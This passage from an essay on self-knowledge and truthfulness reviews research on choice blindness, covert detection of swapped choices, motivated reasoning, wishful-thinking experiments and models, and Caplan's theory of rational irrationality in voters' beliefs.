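The Lund group then took the method to a supermarket. In *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), 180 shoppers compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn it over and offer the shopper the rejected product for a second try. Even when the pair was cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or mango and Pernod (aniseed-flavoured) tea, shoppers noticed no more than a fifth of the swaps immediately and fewer than half overall.

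McLaughlin and Somerville (2013), in *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, studied a more serious decision, though still with imaginary money. People in Ireland divided a pension contribution among three to six funds, and an experimenter typed their choices into a computer. In two of the five rounds, the experimenter replaced one fund with another before asking them to explain the portfolio on the screen. Participants caught between 28.5% and 37.2% of the swaps. The session ended as soon as someone noticed a swap, so the higher figure assumes that those who caught the first would also have caught the second.

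Only 20% of the explanations for unnoticed swaps were confabulations that justified the substituted fund. For example, one person who had chosen a low-risk fund of American and European bonds was shown an Asian fund instead and praised the "big boom" in Asia. In 62% of the explanations, people described the fund they had originally picked. One said he or she had picked a biotech fund because it held European government bonds, which was true of the original fund. These people remembered their reasons but had not looked carefully at the screen, so they attached those reasons to the wrong name. The remaining explanations were vague or empty.

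Witnesses to a crime do much better, at least at first. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *‘This Is the Person You Selected’*, showed people films of staged crimes. In one experiment, the viewers chose the most likeable person in each film. In the others, they had to pick people from the films out of a line-up. The table compares the results with those of the earlier studies.

| Choice | Study | Swaps reported at once | Reported at once or later |
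|---|---|---|---|
| More attractive face | Johansson and colleagues | 13% | At most 26% |
| Jam | Hall and colleagues | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | Hall and colleagues | 14% | 32% |
| Pension funds | McLaughlin and Somerville | 25% | 28.5–37.2% |
| Most likeable person in a film | Sagana and colleagues | 74% | 79% |
| Person recognized in a line-up, swapped immediately | Sagana and colleagues | 65–68% | 94–100% |
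| Person recognized in a line-up, swapped 48 hours later | Sagana and colleagues | 32% | 61% |

The totals for jam and tea include shoppers who merely said that the second sample tasted or smelled different. The results vary so widely that there is little point in asking how choice-blind people are in general. Viewers of the films usually preferred a victim or a bystander to the criminal, and Sagana and colleagues suspect that these roles made the swaps easy to spot. The drop after two days suggests that memory also matters a great deal.

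### Do people notice more when the choice matters to them?

One objection is that nobody cares much about a stranger's face or a spoonful of jam. Hall and colleagues reply that the same objection would apply to almost all psychological research on decisions. They accept that the effect has limits, and that anyone would notice a stranger swapped for their spouse at the altar.

People can also be misled about their own moral and political opinions, which ought to matter more to them than jam. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), from a group at the University of Tübingen, reports that the Lund researchers reversed people's moral attitudes moments after they had stated them, and shifted voters' intentions by altering their answers to political questions. In 2026 other researchers tried similar swaps on people who rate AI systems' answers.

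The Tübingen group also cites studies in which personal relevance seemed to help people notice changes. Children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85% of swaps. Adults who saw altered versions of their own answers about misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, caught almost all the changes. People with strong opinions on a subject are also more likely to notice changes to their answers. But *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 study in which relevance to the self made no difference.

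The things that matter to people are usually also things they know well, so the effects of caring and knowing are hard to separate. A student who once cheated in an exam has a stake in questions about cheating, but also remembers doing it. The pension study separates the two a little. People who knew more about finance were more likely to notice a swap, while people who already had a pension were 25 percentage points less likely to, even though the subject presumably concerned them more. McLaughlin and Somerville guess that pension holders found the task less interesting. These are only correlations among 98 people, but they fit the idea that knowledge helps more than a personal stake does.

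In the supermarket experiment, half the shoppers heard that they would take home the product they chose, which gave them a reason to make sure they had the right one. The gift made no difference for jam, but for tea it lowered detection of the swap from 46.3% to 19.6%. Hall and colleagues considered whether a gift makes people less willing to complain, but thought it more likely that some shoppers without a gift had claimed to notice a swap when they hadn't. On either explanation, shoppers' reports did not always match what they noticed.

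### The Tübingen experiments

The Tübingen researchers tested whether people who say nothing have really missed the swap. In their first experiment, 41 people viewed 30 pairs of colour photographs on a computer. From each pair, they picked the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. In 16 rounds, a single photograph then appeared for five seconds, and they had to explain why they had chosen it. In eight of those rounds, it was the one they had rejected. The researchers had not told them to watch for mistakes, and used no sleight of hand to persuade them that their own memory was at fault.

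At the end, the researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30. Participants had reported 56.4% of the swaps at once, and the sheet raised the total to 92.1%. They never reported 23 of the 328 swaps (7%), and the researchers set aside three more because the participants' remarks were ambiguous. Participants later identified 115 (83%) of the 138 swaps they had clearly not reported at first. Ten people had mentioned no swaps during the session, but on average they picked out almost seven of the eight from the sheet.

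Picking out a swap afterwards doesn't prove that a person noticed it at the time. The researchers acknowledge that once people know about the swaps and can see both photographs, they may work out which ones were switched. But before revealing anything, the researchers asked whether participants had noticed anything special, and 30 of the 41 mentioned the wrong pictures. One participant, who never reported a swap while explaining the choices, reacted to the first two with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for the picture anyway.

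Nine of the ten silent participants said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight of the ten said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. Most of the participants who began to object only later said they had at first blamed a wrong key or a fault in the experiment.

An eye tracker measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. The pupils widened more after a swap than in an ordinary round, by about the same amount whether or not the person objected. This is weaker evidence than the memory test. An earlier eye-tracking study by members of the Lund group also found wider pupils after unreported swaps, but the group attributed this to mental effort in people who were unaware of the swap. Pupil size in the Tübingen experiment also did not predict which swaps a person would report. For swaps that participants neither reported nor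 remembered, the researchers had only 16 usable recordings, too few to show much.

The researchers also told 21 participants that each correct choice would improve their chances in a raffle for four €50 coupons. This incentive had no significant effect on how many swaps they reported. The estimate leaned towards fewer reports, but it was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. Both groups already described themselves as highly motivated, with averages of 6.2 and 5.6 out of 7. The raffle also rewarded choosing the higher-scoring photograph, so participants had no direct reward for catching a swap. The result is therefore weak evidence that having something to gain makes no difference.

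In the second experiment, 23 people judged black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much like those used in Lund. They reported 59.8% of the swaps immediately, about as many as before, but remembered the swaps much less well. They picked out only 43.5% of the swaps from the sheet, and they never reported 26.1%. They later identified 29% of the swaps they had not reported immediately, compared with 83% for the colour photographs.

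The researchers combine the two experiments and estimate that people had covertly detected 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report, but the results differed greatly between the experiments. The evidence for covert detection is strong for colour photographs, but many people may have missed the face swaps. Even so, the memory test probably underestimates how many noticed. Participants failed to pick out almost half of the face swaps they had objected to aloud minutes earlier, so they could easily have forgotten others that they noticed without saying so.

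### How far does this explain the Lund results?

Participants in Lund immediately objected to 13% of the swapped faces, while those in Tübingen objected to about 60%. The procedures differed in ways that would affect both whether participants noticed a swap and whether they mentioned it. The Tübingen experiment included eight swaps rather than three, and participants had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice. They could also blame a computer for the wrong picture, whereas Lund participants were handed the card by an experimenter, so to object they had to doubt either their own memory or the experimenter.

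Marchant and colleagues tested how trust in the experimenter affects whether people report a swap. Students chose between faces on a computer, and could press a button marked "I chose the other card" when explaining a choice. After the eighth round, some saw a fake Windows error message. An actor posing as a researcher came to fix it, either confidently or while admitting that he didn't really know how. At the next swap, 44% of those who had met the incompetent researcher pressed the button, compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error. By the last swap, the differences were no longer significant. In two further experiments, people heard or read beforehand that the experimenters were either experts or rather unreliable. Those led to doubt the experimenters again reported the first swap more often.

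A bumbling researcher doesn't make two faces easier to tell apart, so the other students could probably have noticed more than they reported. But they may not have consciously noticed it. Marchant and colleagues suggest that a swap produces a faint sense of error, which people report only if it is strong enough. On this account, a weaker sense is enough when people think the experimenters may make mistakes. The two later experiments fit this, because people who doubted the experimenters also pressed the button slightly more often when there was no swap.

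Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) found an even larger effect using an elicitation interview, in which an interviewer guides a person back through what they did and experienced. Marchant and colleagues report that participants in that study detected 33% of swaps under ordinary conditions and 80% with the interview. The interview may have strengthened people's memory of the choice, or it may have made them more willing to speak. Either way, the result counts against the idea that people have no access to their choices. Nisbett and Wilson had written that their own studies didn't show that people could never be accurate, and had mentioned coaching in introspection as a possible test.

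The Lund researchers have good reasons to think that many of their participants were not pretending. Participants were often astonished to learn about the swaps. Shoppers who accepted the wrong jam were as confident in their choice as shoppers who had received the right one. *From change blindness to choice blindness* (Johansson, Hall and Sikström, 2008) reports that people who took a memory test afterwards often remembered the swapped picture as the one they had chosen. Someone silently playing along would have no obvious reason to misremember.

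Objecting to an outcome isn't a perfect sign of self-knowledge either. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) produced the reverse of choice blindness. When people got the face they wanted through an incorrect action, they rejected it very confidently. People seem to check an outcome against what they did as well as what they wanted.

Choice blindness experiments probably include at least two kinds of people, those who miss the swap and those who notice it but keep quiet. The proportions depend on the pictures, the delay and how awkward it is to complain. In the original face experiment, participants did not immediately report 87% of the swaps, but that figure can't be taken as the rate at which healthy people fail to know what they chose.

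### Noticing the swap and giving reasons anyway

Covert detection matters to the argument about caring because it changes which part of truthfulness fails, accuracy or sincerity. A participant who misses the swap and praises the wrong woman's hair is sincere but inaccurate, much like a confabulating patient. If she notices the swap and still explains why she "chose" the picture, she is insincere, because she has an accurate belief about her choice and doesn't express it.

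Giving reasons for a choice one did not make isn't always a serious failure. Most of the silent participants in Tübingen thought the wrong pictures were part of the task, so they may have answered like someone arguing an assigned side in a debate. Others seem to have changed their minds. One said the two pictures looked similar, "but then this one - it looks more vivid". That may well be an honest reason to like the picture, though it doesn't explain the original choice. Still, the researchers had asked people to explain their choice, and several gave reasons for a choice they knew they hadn't made.

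Covert detectors pose a different problem for the causal reading than brain-damaged patients do. The patients cared but couldn't check what they said, whereas covert detectors can check, and some keep quiet because they care about other things, such as doing the task properly or not accusing the experimenter of a mistake. Caring more about how they appear would presumably make them less truthful.

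A defender of the causal reading can answer that nothing important depended on the photographs, and that people who don't care whether their reasons are true will say whatever the situation calls for. Frankfurt's description of bullshit is the same, and it fits the silent participants fairly well, so their behaviour supports the defender's view more than it undermines it. The experiments would count much more against that view if people kept inventing reasons when they badly wanted to tell the truth, but none of the swaps described here tested that.

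Sagana and colleagues describe a real case in which a witness at a police line-up said, "I think it's number six." The official running the line-up wrote down number seven, who was the suspect, and read this back. Neither the witness nor a solicitor who was present objected. The police charged the suspect, and the defendant's solicitor found the mistake only two years later, while reviewing the tapes during the appeal. Sagana and colleagues call this an apparent case of choice blindness, but the witness may equally have noticed the wrong number and been reluctant to correct an official. Caring about justice might have made the witness listen more closely, but a reluctant witness would also have had to care about it more than about avoiding an awkward moment.

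## How a stake in the answer can bend belief

A participant who noticed a swapped photograph and kept quiet had an accurate belief and didn't express it. What people stand to gain or lose may also change the belief itself, so that they sincerely say something the evidence doesn't support. The parity objection depends heavily on cases like this, but they are hard to establish because a false belief in someone with a lot at stake doesn't show that the stake produced it.

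Psychologists argued for decades over whether a stake in the answer bends belief. A student who blames a failed exam on unfair questions might be protecting her self-esteem, or she might be drawing a sensible conclusion from having passed every other exam. In the 1970s, critics pointed out that they could explain the supposed cases of wishful thinking by what people already believed, without mentioning what those people wanted.

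### Building a case for the answer one wants

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Ziva Kunda, a psychologist then at Princeton, blamed the stalemate partly on psychologists' failure to work out how a wish could alter a belief. She distinguished between an accuracy goal, which is to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is, and a directional goal, which is to reach a particular conclusion. A stake in being right usually gives people an accuracy goal, and a stake in the answer gives them a directional one. Kunda argued that both goals influence which memories and methods of reasoning people use to answer a question. People who want to be accurate use the methods they consider best, while people who want a certain answer use the ones most likely to produce it.

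People can't simply decide to believe what they want to be true. Kunda proposed that they try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. The bias comes in as they build the case, because they search their memory for facts on one side. They feel objective throughout because they don't realize that, with a different wish, they would have remembered other facts and perhaps reached the opposite conclusion.

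Kunda and two colleagues tested the memory search by leading some students to think that introversion was desirable and others that extraversion was. The students then had to recall occasions when they had been shy or outgoing. Those led to favour introversion recalled shy behaviour sooner and more often. Students' ratings of their own personalities also shifted, but within limits. Extraverts led to favour introversion still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than introverts did.

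In another study, people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. Men showed no such difference, which suggests that the heavy users' doubts didn't simply come from knowing more about caffeine or having a higher opinion of it. That difference among women also disappeared when the article described the risk to them as minor. In a later experiment on how people resist such articles, readers who had reason to dislike a study's conclusion listed fewer strengths in its methods, but they could still tell the stronger parts from the weaker ones.

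The need for a justification may also explain why wishes sometimes don't affect beliefs. People who expect to go on a date with someone usually rate that person as more likeable than other people do. In one experiment they didn't, and Kunda points out that the men in it had learned little about the woman beyond her preferences in things like food and colours. They may have had nothing on which to base a flattering view of her. This is a guess made after the fact, and the experiment also differed from the others in other ways that could explain the result.

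Kunda thought that people whose only goal is to be accurate generally reason more carefully. But she suspected that wanting to be accurate could make matters worse for someone who also wants a particular answer. A person who has a lot to lose from a mistake may work harder to justify the belief they like, and so find more to support it. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this. If she was right, that would weaken the causal reading, which depends on the extra effort people make when they care leading them towards the truth.

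### Weighing comfort against error

Economists have tried to work out how large the bias should be. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) presents a mathematical theory in which people hold whatever beliefs give them the most happiness over their lives. Optimism makes the present more pleasant but leads to worse decisions. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) treats beliefs as goods that people value partly for comfort and partly for accuracy, usually without realizing that they are trading one for the other.

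A formula much simpler than theirs is enough to illustrate the idea. Consider again the woman waiting for a biopsy result. Let p be the probability that the lump is harmless, given her evidence, and b the probability she actually believes. Let s be how comforting it is to believe that the lump is harmless, and k how costly it is to be wrong. Suppose her belief settles at the value of b that maximizes

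s·b − (k/2)(b − p)²

The first part is comfort, which rises steadily as she becomes more hopeful. The second part is the cost of error, which rises with the square of the distance between her belief and the evidence. The total is highest where a little more hope would add exactly as much cost as comfort, which happens when s = k(b − p). Rearranging this gives

b = p + s/k

Her bias is therefore s divided by k, as long as b stays between 0 and 1. If p is 0.3, s is 0.2 and k is 1, she believes there is a 50% chance that the lump is harmless. If the comfort doubles to 0.4, her estimate rises to 70%. If the comfort stays at 0.2 but k rises to 4, her estimate is 35%, close to the 30% that the evidence supports.

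Some optimism always leaves her better off in this model because small errors do little harm. With the original values, raising her belief from 0.30 to 0.31 adds 0.002 of comfort and only 0.00005 of harm. Brunnermeier and Parker's fuller theory gives the same result, which is their main reason for expecting people to be slightly optimistic about most things.

If s and k both double, or grow by any other common factor, their ratio doesn't change, so the woman still believes 50%. This is the most important result for the debate about caring, because both numbers often rise when something matters more to people. A biopsy matters more to her than a sore throat both because her treatment depends on getting the answer right and because one answer is much more welcome than the other. In this model, higher stakes make people more accurate only if the harm from error grows faster than the comfort.

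Brunnermeier and Parker don't think anyone actually does this calculation. They suggest that people start out optimistic without knowing it, then think harder about questions where a mistake would do them more harm. Bénabou and Tirole add that people have a stronger motive to ignore bad news when they have invested a lot in something they can't easily sell, such as a house.

Mayraz (2013), in *Wishful Thinking*, proposes a different mechanism, in which wanting an outcome makes it seem more likely, before the person has thought about the decisions ahead. The wish acts like an extra piece of evidence. In the model, a person's belief in each outcome is proportional to p·e^(ψr), where p is the probability they would give it if they didn't care which outcome occurred, r is how good it would be for them, and ψ is how prone they are to wishful thinking.

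With only two outcomes, then, the wish multiplies the odds of the better one. On the woman's evidence, the odds of a harmless lump are 3 to 7. If her wish multiplies them by 7/3, they become even, which is the same 50% as before. If the difference in value between the two outcomes doubles, her wish multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, making them 7 to 3, or 70%. But the formula doesn't include the harm from a mistaken belief, so the models' predictions differ once that harm changes.

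| What changes | Her belief if she trades comfort against error | Her belief in Mayraz's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original values) | 50% | 50% |
| The comfort doubles | 70% | 70% |
| The cost of error rises to 4 | 35% | 50% |
| The comfort and the cost of error both double | 50% | 70% |

An experimenter can therefore compare the two models by paying people more for being right and seeing whether their bias shrinks.

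### When one mistake is worse than the other

Both models leave out that the two possible mistakes about the biopsy have very different consequences. The psychologists James Friedrich (1993) and Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman (1996) proposed that people test their ideas in a way that avoids the most harmful mistakes. The philosopher Alfred Mele drew on their work in *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001) to explain how people can deceive themselves without intending to.

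The simplest version of the idea is a rule for action. Suppose a hypothesis has probability P. A false alarm, which is acting on the hypothesis when it is false, costs F. A miss, which is ignoring it when it is true, costs M. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − P)F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of PM. Acting is cheaper when

P > F/(F + M)

Suppose a woman finds a lump, and ignoring a cancer would be 19 times as bad as losing an afternoon to an unnecessary doctor's visit. She should see a doctor if she thinks the chance of cancer is more than 1 in 20, or 5%. If the unnecessary visit were 19 times as bad as ignoring a cancer, she should wait until she thought the chance was more than 95%.

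A woman who sees a doctor about a lump because of a 6% chance of cancer hasn't distorted any belief. She thinks the lump is almost certainly harmless, and she may well be right. The rule determines what to do at a given probability without changing the probability. To explain biased belief, Friedrich, Trope and Liberman must further assume that people also use the costs of error to decide when they have enough evidence to stop looking and make up their minds.

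Mele's example is a CIA agent accused of treason, whose parents and colleagues have the same evidence. For his parents, the worst mistake would be to believe him guilty when he is innocent. For his colleagues, it would be to trust a traitor. His parents will therefore want much more evidence before they believe he is guilty, and may end up believing he is innocent when his colleagues don't. Mele also uses the theory to explain beliefs that nobody would want. A jealous husband may become convinced on slight evidence that his wife is unfaithful, even though the thought makes him miserable, because he dreads being fooled.

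This complicates the difference between a stake in being right and a stake in the answer. The husband has a stake in being right because either mistake would hurt him, but one would hurt much more, so he demands less evidence for the belief that avoids it. The theory's weakness is that the harm from a mistake includes how people feel about being wrong, which is hard to measure. If a husband trusts his wife too much, a theorist can always say that he dreaded accusing her unjustly.

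### A lawsuit and the price of wheat

In the best-known experiment on stakes and belief, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and two colleagues gave pairs of people the same file from a lawsuit over a traffic accident. One person represented the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant. They had to negotiate a settlement, and delays cost them money. As Bénabou and Tirole describe, each person also privately predicted the judge's award and could earn money for accuracy. Some learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only afterwards.

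*Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, a 1997 review by Babcock and Loewenstein, describes an experiment in which pairs of people tried to settle a legal case where the plaintiff was asking for $100,000. When people learned their side before reading about the case, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their side afterwards, the gap was about $7,000, and 6% of pairs failed to settle. In a further experiment, asking bargainers to list the weaknesses in their own case reduced failures from 35% to 4%.

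The effect of the order fits Kunda's account well, since people who already had a side could read the file for material that supported it. But they might have done so without wishing anything were true. Mayraz objects that the bargainers had to argue their side, so they had a practical reason to look for useful arguments. They may have based their predictions on what they had read most closely, without allowing for how selectively they had read. A lawyer preparing for trial could make the same mistake even about a client she dislikes.

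An earlier paper with the same title, *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz 2011), reports an experiment designed to avoid this problem. It divided 145 Oxford students into "farmers", who earned more if the price of wheat ended up high, and "bakers", who earned more if it ended up low. Everyone saw the same 12 price charts and predicted a later price on each, with a bonus for accuracy. The students did not have to argue for anything, and the price of wheat did not reflect on their intelligence or character. A cautious farmer even had a reason to predict a low price, since the accuracy bonus would then come when their other earnings were low. The farmers nevertheless predicted higher prices than the bakers, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 experiments.

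The gap was larger for charts that students felt less certain about. To test whether people weigh comfort against error, Mayraz raised the maximum accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 in some sessions. Brunnermeier and Parker's theory implies that this should have cut the bias to a fifth, as multiplying k by five would in the formula b = p + s/k. The bias didn't shrink, and the data were clearly inconsistent with a reduction that large. Five pounds is still a small sum, so the result is weak evidence about decisions on which someone's savings depend.

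Students who were more confident in their predictions showed more bias, the opposite of what we would expect if they had found the task hopeless and simply named a price they would like. A more serious problem for the original result is that other researchers, Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez, repeated the experiment in 2022 and found that people leaned slightly towards pessimism.

### Judging a threat

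Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, suspected that laboratory studies of wishful thinking had produced mixed results because they nearly always used rewards rather than threats. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and reported whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt carried a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. They had earlier rated shocks of that strength between 7 and 9 out of 10 for pain.

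Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and accurate answers could earn them money, so they had no practical reason to favour either answer. They answered correctly 72.3% of the time when the pattern was safe and 68.6% of the time when it was dangerous. The dangerous tilt changed from one part of the experiment to the next, so a general preference for saying "left" or "right" could not have caused the difference.

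Four more experiments used money. The table gives people's accuracy on safe patterns minus their accuracy on dangerous ones, so a positive number indicates wishful thinking.

| Experiment | People | What was at stake | What people had to judge | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Electric shock | Tilt of one pattern | 4 |
| 2 | 221 | Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | 17 |
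| 3 | 426 | Losing money | General tilt of eight patterns | 4 |
| 4 | 407 | Losing money | Whether more dots were red or blue | 8.5 |
| 5, first group | 300 | Losing money | Tilt of one pattern | 14 |
| 5, second group | 300 | Gaining money | Tilt of one pattern | −5 |

These experiments are better evidence than the bargaining study that a wish can influence a belief. The participants had no case to argue, and the same people made judgments with the threat attached to each answer in turn. Pressing a button isn't quite the same as believing something, but in the first experiment people also rated their confidence, and it shifted by a similar amount. The payment scheme rewarded honest ratings. In the first four experiments, the bias was stronger when the pattern was harder to judge, as one would expect if people can believe only what the evidence leaves open.

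Engelmann and colleagues had started from a formula much like b = p + s/k, with anxiety about the shock as s and the accuracy bonus as part of k. Their results gave little support to either part. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious, but their bias grew by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also raised the bonus for a correct answer, by as much as 200 times. In the first three experiments, this made people answer more slowly, and those the researchers asked said they were concentrating harder. It didn't make them less biased or more accurate.

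In the fourth experiment, unlike the others, people could get better evidence by making an effort. They had up to 40 seconds to judge whether more of 100 dots were red or blue, which gave them time to count. The 9% who said they always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias. A larger bonus reduced the bias among the 38% who sometimes counted, but not among the 53% who never did. People chose whether to count, so these groups may have differed in other ways, but the pattern suggests that wanting to be right helps when people can get better evidence and make the effort to do so.

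That gives the causal reading limited support. In these experiments, a stake in being right reduced wishful thinking only indirectly, by leading some people to collect evidence that left less room for it. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to the limit that the evidence allows but cannot go beyond it, which is quite close to Kunda's idea that people need to justify what they believe.

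The experiments also illustrate the difference between reliability and accuracy in Williams's sense. The wish made people wrong more often about dangerous patterns and right more often about safe ones. Over all the rounds, the threat of losing money didn't reduce the share of correct answers, so counting them would not have revealed that people were letting what they wanted influence what they thought they had seen.

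### Studies that find no wishful bias

The second group in the fifth experiment could only gain money, and they leaned slightly towards the answer that would earn them less. Engelmann and colleagues think some of them were hedging by reporting no gain, so that they would still have a chance at the accuracy bonus if there really was no gain. The effect was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-loving, which fits this explanation.

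Several other studies that Engelmann and colleagues review found little or no wishful thinking. Coutts (2019) found it in one of three tasks. Barron (2021) found that people who stood to win a money prize gave equal weight to good and bad news about their chances. Krizan and Windschitl (2007) combined the results of many psychological experiments and found that people tend to predict the outcome they want when they have to name one, but that wanting an outcome had no clear effect on how probable they said it was. A football fan may therefore predict that her team will win while giving a fairly realistic estimate of its chances.

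Most of these experiments involved gains, so they are compatible with the idea that fear distorts belief more than hope does. That is a much narrower claim than the popular one that people believe whatever they like. It also would not explain the results for the wheat farmers, who had nothing to fear except a smaller payment.

Researchers also dispute whether people learn more from good news than from bad. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as cancer or robbery. They then told people how common each misfortune was and asked for a new estimate. People changed their estimates more when the true figure was lower than their estimate than when it was higher. Sharot and her colleagues concluded that people play down bad news about their future.

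Critics, including Shah and colleagues (2016) and Burton and colleagues (2022), have argued that rational people could produce the same result. Suppose a woman thinks that the average person has a 20% chance of getting a disease. She puts her own chance at 10%, half the average, because nobody in her family has had it. She then learns that the true average is 15%. This is good news for her, and she should lower her own estimate to roughly 7.5%. But 15% is higher than her first estimate of 10%, so the researchers would count it as bad news and conclude that she had ignored it. Most people put their own risk below average, and for them this misclassification can only make them appear to ignore bad news.

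Sharot and Neil Garrett have replied that the difference remains when they also ask people what they think the average risk is and sort the news accordingly. But Burton and colleagues found a similar difference for events that were neither good nor bad, where people had nothing to wish for. That strongly suggests that the method itself can produce the pattern. People may still be biased in this way, but experiments on life events are now poor evidence that they are.

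Bénabou and Tirole rely more on experiments in which people learn how they rank against others. In two such experiments, people responded roughly as they should to good news about their intelligence and too little to bad news. Those who had heard mostly bad news were willing to pay to avoid learning their exact rank. Engelmann and colleagues note that later studies of this kind have had mixed results.

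A memory experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe comes closer to confabulation. People answered four questions from an intelligence test. Two months later they saw those questions and two new ones, all with the answers, and earned money for correctly remembering how they had done. For the two new questions, 56% of people "remembered" answering correctly and 9% "remembered" answering incorrectly. People also remembered a wrong answer as right six times as often as the reverse. Vanity is an obvious explanation, but some people may also have found the answers they had just seen so familiar that they assumed they had known them all along.

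### Patients who would rather not know

In medicine, people can have an enormous stake both in knowing the truth and in what it turns out to be. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age, and someone with an affected parent has a 50% chance of developing it. Bénabou and Tirole report that many people at risk refuse the genetic test, although it is free, accurate and available anonymously.

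Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey studied people at risk of Huntington's disease in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013). Few took the genetic test before they had symptoms. Those who hadn't taken it were too optimistic about their chances, and they made decisions about retirement and other matters much as if they didn't have the disease. People who knew they had it made quite different plans. The researchers use Brunnermeier and Parker's theory to explain why people avoid the test, since taking it may mean giving up a hope that makes daily life bearable.

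The people with the lowest risk were the least willing to take the test. This fits the theory, since they had the most hope to lose, but they also had the least reason to suspect that they were ill. Engelmann and colleagues add that nobody varied how much these people wanted to be healthy, so their optimism may have had some other source. If wanting to be healthy did affect their beliefs, it did so mainly by keeping them from taking the test, which would have settled the question. They could then sincerely say that they felt fine about the future.

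In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (2012), Jane Weeks and colleagues surveyed 1,193 people in the United States who were having chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had spread. Chemotherapy can lengthen such patients' lives and ease their symptoms, but it almost never cures them. Yet 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer gave answers showing that they had not understood how unlikely a cure was.

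These figures probably overstate how many people expected a cure, because patients who thought it only slightly possible also counted as mistaken. Some may have been expressing hope or a determination to keep going rather than estimating their chances. Their doctors may also be partly responsible. Patients who thought their doctor communicated very well were more likely to be mistaken, perhaps because patients like doctors more when they leave room for hope.

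Patients deciding whether to spend their last months on a treatment with severe side effects have about as large a stake as anyone could, both in being right and in what the answer is. The survey didn't compare these patients with people who had less to fear, so it can't separate the effects of the two stakes or show that hope caused the mistakes. But most of the patients got the question wrong, so having a great deal to lose was clearly not enough to make them accurate.

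## Believing what one's group or audience rewards

The cancer patients in Weeks's survey had a great deal to lose by being wrong about chemotherapy. A voter has almost nothing to lose by being wrong about tariffs, because one vote hardly ever decides an election, but may lose friends by disagreeing with them about tariffs. If what people stand to lose shapes what they believe, political opinions should be especially unreliable.

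### What a false belief costs a voter

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the American economist Bryan Caplan treats comforting beliefs as something people buy. He argues that people enjoy some beliefs more than others and indulge in the enjoyable ones more when being wrong does them little harm, which he calls rational irrationality. A surgeon may like to think that he operates well while drunk, but acting on that belief would end his career. Believing that the earth began in 4004 BC, as Bishop Ussher did, has no such effect on a person's work or daily life.

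Voters likewise lose little from their own false political beliefs. In *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*, a set of encyclopedia entries, Caplan imagines a tariff that would make every voter $1,000 worse off. Each voter also gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that tariffs do good. If d is the chance that one vote decides the election, the false belief costs a voter $1,000 × d on average. That is less than $10 whenever d is below 1%, and d is far below 1% in a national election. So everyone believes in the tariff, votes for it, and ends up $990 worse off. In the formula b = p + s/k, the voter's k is close to zero, so even a little comfort can produce a large bias.

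Like Brunnermeier and Parker, Caplan thinks people hold comfortable beliefs by default and reason carefully only when they expect a mistake to hurt them. Someone who is "sure" that poverty in poor countries will get worse often hesitates when asked to bet on it at ten-to-one odds. His most striking example is Stalin, who let the quack biologist Trofim Lysenko take over Soviet genetics, partly because real genetics offended Marxist philosophers. Relativity and quantum mechanics offended them too. But the scientist in charge of the atomic project warned that rejecting those theories would mean giving up the bomb, and a planned purge of physics never took place. This example is better evidence about policy than about belief, since a dictator who wants a bomb can leave physicists alone without changing his mind about physics.

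Caplan's theory of rational irrationality fits well with the causal reading, on which caring about truth makes a speaker truthful. The theory holds that voters go wrong because they lack a stake in being right, and that they would do better if they had one. Caplan opens his chapter with a passage in which Descartes expects to find more truth in people's reasoning about their own affairs, where they would suffer for bad judgment, than in a scholar's speculations.

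Voters may also be wrong because they don't know much. Caplan replies that ignorant voters should make random errors, which would cancel out, whereas real voters lean the same way. In a 1996 survey, 250 economists and 1,510 other Americans gave significantly different answers to 34 of 37 questions about the economy, and the public was much more pessimistic about foreign trade. Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), a reply to Caplan, recalls a conference of economists who thought foreign aid was disastrous and survived because its supporters had unsavoury motives. A simpler explanation is that the supporters had never heard the economists' arguments. Ignorance can also lead people to make the same error. A factory closing is easier to see than the jobs that cheaper imports create elsewhere, so even people with no wish to believe anything about trade could all misjudge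 it in the same way.

### What dissent costs

Caplan notes that historical errors like Ussher's can hurt people mainly through what others think of them, and writes that "the danger is deviance, not error." A man alone on a desert island can safely believe anything about history. If a second castaway arrives with bizarre views, the first man may lose the newcomer's respect by holding sensible ones.

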